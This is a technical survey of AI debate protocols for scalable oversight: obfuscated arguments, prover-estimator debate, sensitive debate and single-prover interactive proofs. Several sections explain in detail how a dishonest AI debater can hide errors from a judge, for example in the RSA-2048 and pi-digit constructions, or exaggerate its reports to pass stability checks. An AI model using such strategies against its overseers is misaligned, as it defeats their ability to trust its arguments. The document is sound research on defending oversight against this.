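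Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits that is the product of two primes. No publicly known method can find those primes in feasible time, although a fast test shows that the number is not prime. Suppose a dishonest proponent claims that it is prime. If a number is not prime, it has a factor no larger than its square root, so the proponent can choose some X and argue, in a slightly tidied version of their example:

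- no number from 2 to X divides RSA-2048;
- no number from X + 1 to its square root divides RSA-2048.

Exactly one of these claims is false, but the challenger cannot tell which. The proponent chooses X so that each is equally likely to be the false one, and splits the disputed range again in the next round. A challenger who could always pick the false claim would factor RSA-2048 in about a thousand rounds. Without that ability, the challenger has to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row, because one wrong guess leaves the proponent defending a true claim.

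The proponent can do the same in pure logic. To defend a false claim F, the proponent picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and argues for two claims, "A" and "if A, then F". For example, F could be "7 is even" and A could be "the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of π is odd". The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false otherwise, but neither debater knows which one is false.

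The proponent then defends A by picking another such statement B and arguing "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". Both are true if A is true, but if A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. The proponent can treat "if A, then F" in the same way, which gives four claims, of which exactly one is false. After twenty levels, only one of the 1,048,576 claims is false.

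The method is looser for physics questions. The dishonest debater looks for a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and supports the answer if everyone accepts it. After repeating this many times, the debater either is defending something true or has many false assumptions from which the answer follows easily.

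The judge cannot rule against every long argument whose critic says "there is an error somewhere", because a critic can also say this about a correct argument. In the RSA-2048 debate, the honest side shows that the fast test rejects the number and proves that the test is correct. The dishonest side can then object that some step of the proof must be wrong, without saying which. Checking individual steps rarely helps the judge tell an honest argument from a dishonest one, since all the steps in the first are correct and so are almost all the steps in the second.

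Barnes and Christiano think a judge could avoid being misled in this case, because the proof is clearly easier to check than the claim about factors. They found no such difference in difficulty in the physics debates. One honest argument had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. On the final claim where the debaters disagreed most, one put the probability near 100% and the other at 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of such a claim to favour the honest side, a requirement Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

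### Which part of the winning strategy fails

In an obfuscated argument, as in bisection, a false claim always has a false part for the challenger to pick. However, the challenger cannot tell which part is false, because for RSA-2048 it would have to check a range too long to search in practice. A winning strategy therefore exists, but the challenger has no feasible way to work out its moves.

A challenger who picks parts at random is more likely to find an error if there are many, so a dishonest proponent makes only a few. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute about how many numbers in a long range have some property. The debaters can count exactly only over short ranges and otherwise use an estimate that is right on average. Suppose the proponent overstates the total by 1,000 and divides the excess evenly between the two halves at each split. After ten splits, the disputed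 range has an excess of about one. If that range is still too long to count, then after ten more random choices there is only about a one in a thousand chance that the disputed range contains the error.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could show that an enormous argument was sound by unpacking small parts of it. They now think that if the debaters have only polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, whose arguments a debater can write out in full, as in doubly-efficient debate. But in their view, human experts can justifiably be 90% confident of far more answers than they could justify step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time. The expert may rely on concepts the layperson lacks, or on a sense of what works gained from many past cases. A model that has learned from data may be in the same position. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from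 the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of three things debate still needs to reward the right behaviour.

Barnes and Christiano still trust arguments that are short enough for a random search to find an error, and arguments that are robust enough to be right unless they contain many errors. The main response to their problem builds on robustness.

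### Asking the challenger for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the challenger, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. It does not have to find the error. The proponent, called the prover, then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) give a shorter account of the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*.

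1. The proponent answers the question yes or no. The challenger states the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. The proponent says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q parts. A fixed rule says whether the claim holds, given the answers to the parts.
3. The challenger gives each part a probability, which may depend on the answers to earlier parts. The challenger can thus express the belief that exactly one part is false without knowing which.
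4. The judge draws a random set of answers from these probabilities, applies the rule, and compares the result with the challenger's earlier probability for the whole claim.
5. The proponent picks one part, and the debate returns to step 2 with that part as the claim.
6. After d splits, human judgement settles the part that remains.

Let p be the challenger's probability for a claim, and let z be 1 if the claim comes out true, whether by the draw or by human judgement, and 0 if it comes out false. The proponent scores z − p after saying "too low", p − z after saying "too high", and nothing after saying "about right". The score is multiplied by a weight that grows each round, and the challenger loses whatever the proponent gains. The proponent also gets a small opening reward if a yes or no drawn with the challenger's first probability matches the proponent's answer.

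Suppose the proponent claims that RSA-2048 is prime and divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and neither debater knows which range contains the factor. The challenger assigns the claim a probability of 0 and each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, on the condition that exactly one range contains a factor. Every set of answers drawn from these probabilities therefore includes one range with a factor, which is consistent with the claim being false.

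The proponent must now say which probability is wrong and in which direction. If it picks a range and says "too low", it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. It gets no opening reward either, because the challenger gave its answer a probability of 0. The proponent cannot find an error in the challenger's probabilities because it has built an argument in which nobody can find the error.

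This depends on the debaters knowing much the same things. A proponent who secretly knew the factor could pick the right range, then say "too high" and receive 0.999. When a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post raised this case, Irving replied that the protocol assumes the debaters have the same abilities, as two copies of one model would, and that it fails if the proponent is much stronger.

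### Why a good challenger exists

The proof covers every proponent, including those that do better than guessing. For a fixed proponent, it starts with arbitrary probabilities for the challenger. Whenever a small test that can query the proponent can distinguish these probabilities from the true answers, the proof shifts them to reduce the difference. A standard result on online gradient descent limits how many corrections are needed before every such test fails. The challenger is then a circuit made up of these corrections, with gates that can query the proponent's strategy, so the computation it needs is a multiple of the proponent's.

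Nobody could carry out this construction, because each correction uses the true answers to the hard questions. It proves only that a suitable challenger of limited size exists, and training would have to find it by other means. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, first tried to train such a challenger, using a language model of one billion parameters and questions about long texts. They report that the debaters settled into uninformative play. But they trained the challenger for accurate probabilities in general, not on the protocol's scores, so the result is weak evidence about larger models trained on the protocol as written.

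### Stability and the 2026 correction

An honest proponent does well only if it can answer every part the argument splits into and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the parts cannot add up to a large error about the whole.

The July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* measures stability by a number ρ. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors tend to occur together. (The smallest such ρ is the fractional block sensitivity of the rule at the true answers.)

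Suppose a conclusion holds if at least two of three studies support it, and all three do. A challenger can claim a 15% chance that two of the studies, picked at random, fail to support it. Each study then has a 10% chance of failing, while the conclusion has a 15% chance. The challenger cannot do better, so ρ is 3/2. If the conclusion needed all three studies, the challenger could claim a 30% chance that one of them, picked at random, fails. Each study would still have a 10% chance of failing, but ρ would be 3.

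The first preprint, from June 2025, defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. It limited the error in each part's conditional probability, meaning its probability given the answers to the earlier parts. If each of the three studies has at most a 10% chance of failing whatever happens to the others, the chance that at least two fail is at most 2.8%. But a challenger can make failures coincide, as in the 15% example, and still be within 10% of the truth about each study alone. The revision therefore uses marginal probabilities, meaning each part's overall probability regardless of the others.

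The change makes the condition harder to satisfy. The first version assumed that errors could halve at every level (ρ = 1/2). Under the new definition, ρ is at least 1 for any split whose conclusion could be overturned, because the challenger can always claim that all the necessary failures happen together.

### What each side can be sure of earning

The protocol's weights ensure that the challenger gains nothing by lying when the argument is stable. They grow by a factor of ρ in each round, from 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> for the opening reward to 1 for the final human judgement. For the three studies, with a single split and ρ = 3/2, the weights are in the ratio 4 : 6 : 9. The proponent correctly claims that the conclusion is true. The table gives the proponent's average score for honest play, using weights of 4, 6 and 9.

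| The challenger's probabilities | Opening reward | Check of the split | Human judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the conclusion and each study | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 40% for the conclusion, 100% for each study | 1.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 40% for the conclusion, 60% for each study | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the challenger is inconsistent, and the check of the split detects this. In the third row, the challenger is consistent because it says that two studies fail together 60% of the time, but human judgement then contradicts it on a single study. In both rows, the challenger loses 1.2 more by lying than it would have by telling the truth.

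Completeness generalises this to d splits. If every split is ρ-stable and the proponent can answer every part, an honest proponent earns at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on average, however powerful the challenger is.

Soundness requires neither condition. For every proponent, there is a challenger of limited size against whom the proponent earns on average at most

P/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η,

where P is the share of questions that the proponent answers correctly and η is a margin that the challenger can reduce by using more computation. A proponent who is right 80% of the time thus earns at most about 80% of what an honest one can secure. This is average-case soundness: it concerns the average over questions drawn from a fixed distribution. On any single question, the proponent may give a false answer and still come out ahead.

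### Why the proponent has to commit first

In the earlier protocols, one honest challenger could defeat every dishonest proponent. Here the proof builds a challenger for each proponent, and that challenger may do badly against a different one. The order of the quantifiers therefore changes from ∃ challenger ∀ proponent to ∀ proponent ∃ challenger.

The guarantee therefore assumes a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, sees it before replying. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower plays its best reply, and the leader plays the strategy that does best given how the follower will reply. The proponent is the leader, and it earns less by answering falsely than by answering honestly when the follower plays its best reply. Let ε now set how closely both players must approach best play. If stability holds and the proponent can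 answer the parts on very nearly all questions, a proponent at an approximate equilibrium answers less than 5ε of the questions wrongly, or less than 5% when ε is 1%.

Training would approximate this by updating the challenger several times for each proponent update, so that the proponent always faces something close to a best reply.

### What drives the cost

The proof bounds the size of the challenger's circuit, in which each gate may query the proponent, by a constant times q · 2<sup>3q</sup> · n · d²/η², where q is the number of parts in each claim and n is the input length. The bound is exponential in q because the challenger must represent a probability for each of the 2<sup>q</sup> combinations of answers to those parts. The factor q · 2<sup>3q</sup> is 1,536 for three parts and about 10.7 billion for ten, so the protocol is feasible only if each claim splits into a handful of parts.

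Stability also affects the resources required. The margin η has to be smaller than 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, or it would obscure the difference between honest and dishonest play, so 1/η² grows at least as fast as ρ<sup>2(d+1)</sup>. In ordinary bisection, a claim is true only if both halves are true, and ρ = 2. A run of a trillion steps takes 40 halvings, so the honest proponent can be sure of earning only about one part in two trillion, which is far too little to detect in training. If each claim instead rests on a majority of nine parts, ρ is 9/5. A debate with six splits can then cover an argument with 531,441 final parts, and the honest proponent can be sure of earning about one part in 61.

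### Correct arguments that the protocol turns down

A correct but delicate argument can fare as badly as an obfuscated one. Suppose an honest proponent knows that every step of a 1,000-step proof is right. The challenger can give the theorem a probability of 0 and each step a probability of 99.9%, on the assumption that exactly one step is wrong, just as it did for the ranges of RSA-2048. The proponent can say "too low" about any step, but gains only 0.001 when a human judge confirms that the step is right.

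If the designers set the weights for ρ = 2, an honest challenger would give up 0.25, so this challenger does much better by denying a true theorem. If they set the weights for ρ = 1,000, the challenger no longer benefits from denying it, but the proponent's guaranteed reward falls to one millionth.

Barnes made this objection in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Barnes admired the formal work but pointed out that the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct, and that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. The revised definition no longer excludes such arguments outright, but the reward for them shrinks as they grow. Barnes thought the difficulty had always been completeness. A judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this and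 still accept the honest arguments that look the same.

The authors reply that the protocol errs towards safety. Without stability, an honest proponent may go unrewarded, but a dishonest one still gains nothing on average. The people running the training can also tell from the proponent's average score whether the training has worked, because an honest proponent with stable arguments would earn at least a known amount. This improves on recursive debate, where an obfuscated argument wins, but it still leaves supervisors without an answer when the only available argument is long and delicate. A computer can check a formal proof without debate, but many arguments about physics or the safety of a design are also long and delicate and have no formal version.

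Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest making arguments more stable by gathering independent evidence for each claim. For example, a programmer whose code is hard to review can supply many tests, so that doubts about any one test matter little. But the protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent. Ten tests written from the same misunderstanding may all pass, and a judge who counts them as ten separate confirmations may accept faulty code. If a debate relies on combining evidence for stability, its safety also depends on that evidence being independent.

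It is also unclear how often such evidence exists. Barnes mentions unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without translated examples, as a case where a system may have the answer but no compact, stable argument for it. Irving agrees that this needs testing, and both want more debates between people, with a standard of success as high as the one from 2019.

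## Allowing only arguments that survive small errors

In prover-estimator debate, the challenger has to put a probability on every part of an argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, requires less of the challenger. The proponent again splits its claim into parts, but now also states an answer to each part. If the challenger shows that small errors in those answers could overturn the claim, the proponent loses. Otherwise, the challenger picks one part at random, with odds determined by the form of the argument, and the debate continues on that part. The challenger therefore never needs to know which part is false.

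### A majority of 99 papers

Suppose an AI system has completed a research project in social science and must defend one of its statistical assumptions. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. The system therefore needs at least 50 such papers.

The proponent says 66 papers support the assumption. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 papers support it, so the proponent is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random will find a false answer with probability at least 17/66, or about one in four.

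If the proponent instead says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, a single false answer makes the claim false. A random pick finds it only one time in 50, and a challenger has to check all 50 to be certain. A conclusion that needs all 99 papers is even more fragile, because a random pick finds a single false answer only one time in 99.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Let f be the rule that combines the answers, and let z be the proponent's list of answers. A set B of parts is a sensitive block if reversing only the answers in B changes the conclusion f(z). When the proponent says 66 papers, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them. When it says 50, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself.

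Now give each sensitive block a weight w<sub>B</sub> of zero or more. The fractional block sensitivity of f at z is the largest possible total weight, on the condition that the blocks containing any one part weigh at most 1 together:

fbs(f, z) = max Σ<sub>B</sub> w<sub>B</sub>, where Σ<sub>B∋i</sub> w<sub>B</sub> ≤ 1 for every part i.

If the weights had to be whole numbers, the largest total would be the number of sensitive blocks that fit without overlapping. With 66 papers and blocks of 17, that number is three. With fractional weights, spread equally over all possible blocks of 17, the total rises to 66/17, or about 3.9.

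The weights show how hard an error can be to find. If we draw a block with probability proportional to its weight, reversing that block always overturns the conclusion, but any given part is in the block with probability at most 1/fbs(f, z).

This is a linear program, meaning a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under linear conditions, and every linear program has a partner called its dual. The dual puts weights t<sub>i</sub> on the parts instead of the blocks. It looks for the smallest total that still gives every sensitive block a weight of at least 1:

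min Σ<sub>i</sub> t<sub>i</sub>, where t<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0 and Σ<sub>i∈B</sub> t<sub>i</sub> ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

The total in the dual can never be smaller than the total in the original problem, because

Σ<sub>B</sub> w<sub>B</sub> ≤ Σ<sub>B</sub> w<sub>B</sub> Σ<sub>i∈B</sub> t<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> t<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>B∋i</sub> w<sub>B</sub> ≤ Σ<sub>i</sub> t<sub>i</sub>.

The best totals are equal by a standard theorem. In the example, giving each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 satisfies the dual, and the total is again 66/17.

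*Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) traces both programs to a 2013 paper by Avishay Tal. Aaronson had already studied a similar quantity called "randomized certificate complexity", and *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) notes that the two definitions differ only by a constant factor. Randomized certificate complexity measures how many places a randomized checker must read to verify an untrusted proof, a task close to the challenger's in a debate.

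The challenger checks each part i with probability t<sub>i</sub> divided by the total of the weights. These probabilities need not be equal. Suppose a conclusion requires that a literature search was complete and that at least two of three studies support it, and the proponent claims that the search was complete and all three studies support the conclusion. The search alone and any pair of studies are sensitive blocks. The best weights are 1 for the search and 1/2 for each study, so the challenger checks the search 40% of the time and each study 20% of the time. Whichever block is false, the challenger finds a false part with probability at least 40%. With equal probabilities, it would find a false claim about the search only 25% of the time.

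| Rule | Parts that the proponent says are true | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen part decides | that part | 1 |
| Majority of 99 | 99 | 1.98 |
| The search and two of three studies | all four | 2.5 |
| Majority of 99 | 66 | 3.9 |
| Majority of 99 | 50 | 50 |
| All 99 needed | 99 | 99 |

The top row shows that an argument can rest on a single premise without being sensitive in this sense, because the challenger knows exactly where to look for an error and can find it.

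### The rules of the debate

Before the debate, the parties agree on the combining rule, the number of splits d and a limit ρ on the fractional block sensitivity.

1. The proponent answers the question yes or no.
2. The proponent splits the current claim into q parts and answers each one. If these answers do not lead to its answer on the claim, it loses.
3. If the fractional block sensitivity at those answers is above ρ, the proponent loses.
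4. Otherwise the challenger draws a part using the odds from the dual, and the proponent now has to defend its answer to that part. The debate returns to step 2.
5. After d splits, human judgement settles the remaining claim. The proponent wins if its answer agrees.

In step 3, a challenger who objects can list some sensitive blocks and their weights, so the judge does not have to trust the challenger. The judge checks that reversing each block changes the conclusion, that the blocks containing any one part have a total weight of at most 1, and that all the weights add up to more than ρ. For the claim about 50 papers, the list is the 50 papers with a weight of 1 each. By linear programming theory, a list of at most q blocks is always enough.

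The judge also needs to know that correct answers to the parts would settle the claim. Otherwise, a proponent could leave unfavourable papers off the list and win by answering truthfully about the rest. The paper assumes that people can easily check whether a split meets this requirement, and that a proponent whose split fails the check loses.

With five splits into 99 parts each, an honest proponent has to answer 495 parts in one debate, although the full tree ends in billions of claims. Prover-estimator debate is feasible only with a few parts in each split. Here, symmetry immediately gives the odds for a majority vote. The odds for an irregular rule may be much harder to find, because the dual has one condition for every sensitive block and 99 parts have about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> possible blocks. The paper's theorems don't bound the work of solving the dual.

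### Why a false claim loses at least once in ρ<sup>d</sup> debates

Suppose the proponent's answer to the current claim is wrong but passes the checks in steps 2 and 3. Let B be the set of parts that the proponent answered wrongly. B cannot be empty, because correct answers to all the parts would lead to the correct answer on the claim.

If we reverse the answers in B, every answer becomes correct and the conclusion changes to the true one, so B is a sensitive block. By the conditions of the dual, the parts in B have a total weight of at least 1, while all the parts together weigh at most ρ. The challenger therefore draws a part in B with probability at least 1/ρ, and the proponent then has to defend another wrong answer.

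The same holds at every split. With probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>, after d splits the proponent either has already lost or is still defending a wrong answer, and then loses when that answer is checked against human judgement. This is true whatever strategy the proponent uses, including one designed to hide errors where nobody can find them.

With ρ = 4 and five splits, a false claim loses at least one debate in 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 on average. If each split has 99 parts, the full tree ends in 99<sup>5</sup> claims, or about 9.5 billion.

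An honest proponent with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject a claim. Over N debates, a false claim survives with probability at most (1 − 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>)<sup>N</sup>, which is less than e<sup>−N/ρ<sup>d</sup></sup>. Running ρ<sup>d</sup> · ln n debates reduces this probability to less than 1/n, which is why the paper gives the number of debates as O(ρ<sup>d</sup> log n). In the example, catching a false claim 99% of the time takes about 4,700 debates, each with one human judgement. One wrong ruling among the 4,700 could reject a true claim, so the judges must not make mistakes.

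The saving disappears when a claim is true only if all its parts are true. In bisection, where ρ = 2, a challenger who picks halves at random needs about as many debates as the run has steps. If a debater falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime and splits the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, the argument has a fractional block sensitivity of 1,000, and the debater loses at once under any reasonable limit on that sensitivity.

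### Honesty as a dominant strategy

A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. Honesty is dominant for the proponent if a suitable argument exists for the true answer and the proponent can answer all its parts, because an honest proponent then wins every debate. If the answer is wrong, a challenger that uses the odds from the dual will almost certainly win at least one debate in a long enough series.

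For the challenger, "dominant" is slightly loose. A challenger who recognises the false part could choose it directly and win sooner, and allowing this would not harm an honest proponent. But the challenger's strategy is already almost certain to win over the whole series, so any other strategy could improve its chances by only a tiny amount.

Here one challenger strategy works against every proponent, whereas prover-estimator debate has only a Stackelberg guarantee, in which the right challenger depends on the proponent it faces. The guarantee here also applies to each question rather than to an average over many. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that dominant strategies should make training more stable, but it reports no training runs. The reward for honesty in any one debate may be small. In the example with 1,024, a lying proponent might win 1,023 debates for each one it loses.

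Honesty can also stop being the best strategy when a true claim has no honest argument that passes the check. Suppose the limit is ρ = 4, there is a single split, and 60 of the 99 papers support the assumption. The claim is true, but the fractional block sensitivity is 60/11, or about 5.5, so a proponent who honestly reports 60 papers loses at once. A proponent who reports 66 passes the check and loses only if the challenger picks one of the six false answers, a one-in-eleven chance. Exaggerating therefore usually wins a single debate, though many repetitions would expose it.

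The protocol may have no winning answer when there is a near tie. If exactly 50 papers support the assumption, an honest "yes" loses immediately. A proponent who falsely answers "no" has to misreport at least 17 papers to pass the check, and repeated debates will expose the misreporting.

### Why other protocols cannot do much better

The paper also proves a lower bound. It combines the challenger and the judge into a single checker who can see the whole tree of claims, question the proponent freely and put up to m questions to the human-judgement oracle. Suppose every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at the true answers. Then some other pattern of human answers reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's probability of accepting it by at most m/ρ<sup>d</sup>. A checker who errs with probability at most ε under either pattern therefore needs

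m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>d</sup>.

When ρ<sup>d</sup> = 1,024, a checker needs at least 820 questions to be right 90% of the time. The protocol reaches that reliability with about 2,400 debates.

For a single split, the proof picks a sensitive block at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Each part belongs to the block with probability at most 1/ρ, so on average the block receives at most that share of the checker's questions, and at least one block must receive no more than this average. Reversing the human answers in that block changes the conclusion, and the checker can detect the change only by asking about the block. Repeating the argument inside each part multiplies the shares, which gives ρ<sup>−d</sup> after d splits.

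The bound counts the challenger's predictions of human judgement as well as questions to real people. It is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks one question but the honest challenger may have to check the entire written record.

It also assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different. If all 99 parts depended on the same question, one answer would settle them all. Real arguments often share premises, for example when many papers analyse the same survey.

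A stronger assumption is that human judgement is a black box, so that the answer to one question reveals nothing about the others, though in practice a reader who finds invented data in one paper will distrust other papers from the same laboratory. Theorists have often obtained stronger results by looking inside a computation, as arithmetization does by rewriting it as polynomials. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgement, because it would require something like reading the code of human judgement.

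The other approach is to use what the challenger knows. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes hoped for a protocol that could recognise when debaters would quickly see which branch of an argument contained a flaw. Such a protocol could accept large, delicate arguments that the limit ρ excludes, but nobody has found one yet.

### Which real arguments qualify

If overturning a conclusion requires errors in at least a fraction ε of the parts, its fractional block sensitivity ρ is at most 1/ε. For example, if at least a tenth of the parts must be wrong, ρ is at most 10. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* predicts that empirical science and legal arguments will meet a condition like this with a small ρ, because they combine many uncertain pieces of evidence.

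Published social science supports this only in part. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, looked for small groups of observations whose removal would change an economic result. Some results survived the removal of 10% of the data, but others changed sign or lost significance when less than 1% was removed. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing one of 16,500 observations changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit.

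That extreme case need not be a problem for a debate. If only this record could overturn the result, the challenger would always check it, and ρ would be 1. The hard cases have many different small groups of records that could each overturn the result.

Conclusions also depend on how researchers analyse their data. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), AI agents reran ten published studies with many defensible choices of method, producing 1,755 estimates. For nine of the ten papers, most of the valid analyses agreed with the published direction of the effect. Two papers have two results each, and I count the stronger one. Most valid analyses found a statistically significant effect in the published direction for only two papers.

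If a debate settled such questions according to the majority of valid analyses, "the effect is positive" would often be a robust claim, but "the effect is positive and significant" usually would not. Five of the papers also included assurances of robustness that their own data did not support.

Long mathematical proofs that need every step do as badly here as in prover-estimator debate. Grouping the steps doesn't help, because for a 1,000-step proof, three levels of ten parts each still multiply to 1,000. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore suggests having debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean and debate only less precise claims. Mathematicians already use Lean for very hard results. When OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, it had fully formalised the results in Lean (Computational Complexity, 2026). The mathematician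 Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems, held back one result because its Lean verification had not finished.

Informal mathematics may be sturdier than a simple chain of deductions. Avigad (2019), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, contrasts fragile formal derivations with the ways mathematicians are reliable without them. Published proofs often contain errors, and *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) cites Avigad's later argument that standard methods work partly because they tolerate small ones. *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2020) modelled the network of dependencies in three proofs, including a computer-checked proof of the four colour theorem. It found that these dependencies could justify near-certainty at error rates that would ruin a simple chain. But the model describes how people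 come to believe a proof, and a dishonest debater could place an error where the dependencies would not reveal it.

Stability alone is also too easy to achieve. In the comments on his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving pointed out that one can rewrite a problem using polynomials so that much independent evidence supports the answer. But an honest proponent may be unable to answer questions about those polynomials.

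In the same comments, Jacob Pfau suggested testing how often stable arguments exist by using questions such as whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

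## Replacing the challenger: proofs from a single prover

Every protocol described so far relies on a capable challenger that wants to win. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue that this assumes too much, because debate is safe only if the two models are equally able, training gives both the right incentives, and one of them tells the truth. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) add that people need oversight most when they do not know whether they can trust any model. Both papers therefore drop the challenger, so the proponent, which may be lying, has to convince the judge alone.

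The challenger in a debate only has to aim at winning, not at the truth, because it wins by exposing a false claim. But two copies of one model may miss the same errors, and if both prefer to let a false claim stand, neither will expose it.

### Random questions instead of a challenger

A judge who bisected a long computation alone, picking halves at random, would almost always end at a correct step and miss the error. Single-prover proofs avoid this problem by rewriting the claim as an equation between polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree have different values at nearly every point, so the judge can catch a false claim about a polynomial by checking almost any point.

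The basic tool is the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced in 1990. Suppose the proponent claims to have counted the ways of making "x or y" true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomial g(x, y) = x + y − xy is 1 when "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false. The count is therefore

g(0, 0) + g(0, 1) + g(1, 0) + g(1, 1) = 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

The judge could add four terms without help, but a formula with a hundred variables has 2<sup>100</sup> terms. As in the bisection example, the parties keep only the remainder after division by 17. In the protocol, x and y may take any value from 0 to 16, not just 0 and 1.

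1. The proponent claims a total c and sends a polynomial s(x), supposedly g(x, 0) + g(x, 1).
2. The judge checks that s(0) + s(1) = c, then picks a random number r and announces it. The claim is now that g(r, 0) + g(r, 1) = s(r).
3. The proponent sends a polynomial t(y), supposedly g(r, y).
4. The judge checks that t(0) + t(1) = s(r), picks a second random number r′, and calculates g(r, r′). The proponent wins if the result equals t(r′).

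Since g contains no squares or higher powers of x or y, the judge accepts only straight lines for s and t. Suppose the judge's random numbers are 5 and 3.

| | True total, 3 | False total, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| s(x) | x + 1 | 2x + 1 |
| s(5) | 6 | 11 |
| t(y) | 5 − 4y | 5 + y |
| t(3) | 10 | 8 |

The sums in steps 2 and 4 are correct in both columns. The judge then calculates g(5, 3) = 5 + 3 − 15 = −7, adds 17 to get 10, and rejects the false total.

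A proponent who claims a false total has to send a false line, which meets the true line at most once. In each round, the judge's random number therefore turns a false claim into a true one with probability at most 1/17, so the judge accepts a false total after two rounds with probability at most 2/17. A larger prime makes this probability negligible. With a hundred variables, none raised above the third power, and a prime near 10<sup>18</sup>, it is at most 300 in 10<sup>18</sup>.

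The random number r must be chosen after the proponent sends its message. A proponent who knew that r would be 5 could send s(x) = 11 − x. This gives the false total, because 11 + 10 = 21 leaves a remainder of 4, but it also gives the true value, 6, at x = 5. The proponent could then tell the truth for the rest of the protocol and win.

### From counting to delegated computation

Adi Shamir extended this method in 1992 to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of languages for which a single prover can convince a polynomial-time judge who tosses coins. In a formula game, the judge needs to know who wins, not how many assignments satisfy the formula. The protocol therefore handles "for every y" by multiplying the polynomial's values at y = 0 and y = 1 instead of adding them, and handles "there is an x" by combining the two values a and b into 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Each multiplication can double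 the polynomial's degree, so the protocol needs extra rounds to reduce it, using the fact that x² = x when x is 0 or 1.

One prover can thus reach the same class as two debaters. But the honest proponent in Shamir's protocol may need exponential time, which no trained model has. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum gave a proof for delegated computation in which the honest proponent needs only polynomially more work than the computation. They write the computation as a layered circuit. Sum-check turns a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer below, until only a claim about the input remains, which the judge can check directly.

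The judge's work grows with the number of layers, so this helps little with long sequential computations. In 2016, Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum gave a constant-round proof for some of these, namely polynomial-time computations whose memory is at most a small fixed power of the input length. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) covers polynomial-space machines that run for up to n<sup>O(log n)</sup> steps, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. The previous record, from 2025, was n<sup>O(√(log n / log log n))</sup> steps. Earlier constructions relied on a method for proving many claims together, which had to be built first. The 2026 construction is direct, which makes it much simpler, and Chen, Hong and colleagues think it will also be easier to improve.

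| Protocol | Computations covered | Judge's time | Honest parties' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection, with a challenger | T steps in S cells | O(S log T) | O(T log T) |
| Shamir, 1992 | all of PSPACE | polynomial in n | exponential |
| Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008 | circuits of depth D | about n + D | polynomial in circuit size |
| Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016 | polynomial time, little memory | almost linear in n | polynomial in n |
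| The direct construction of 2026 | polynomial space, T up to n<sup>O(log n)</sup> | polynomial in n | polynomial in T |

(The entry "about n + D" leaves out factors that are powers of the logarithm of the circuit size.)

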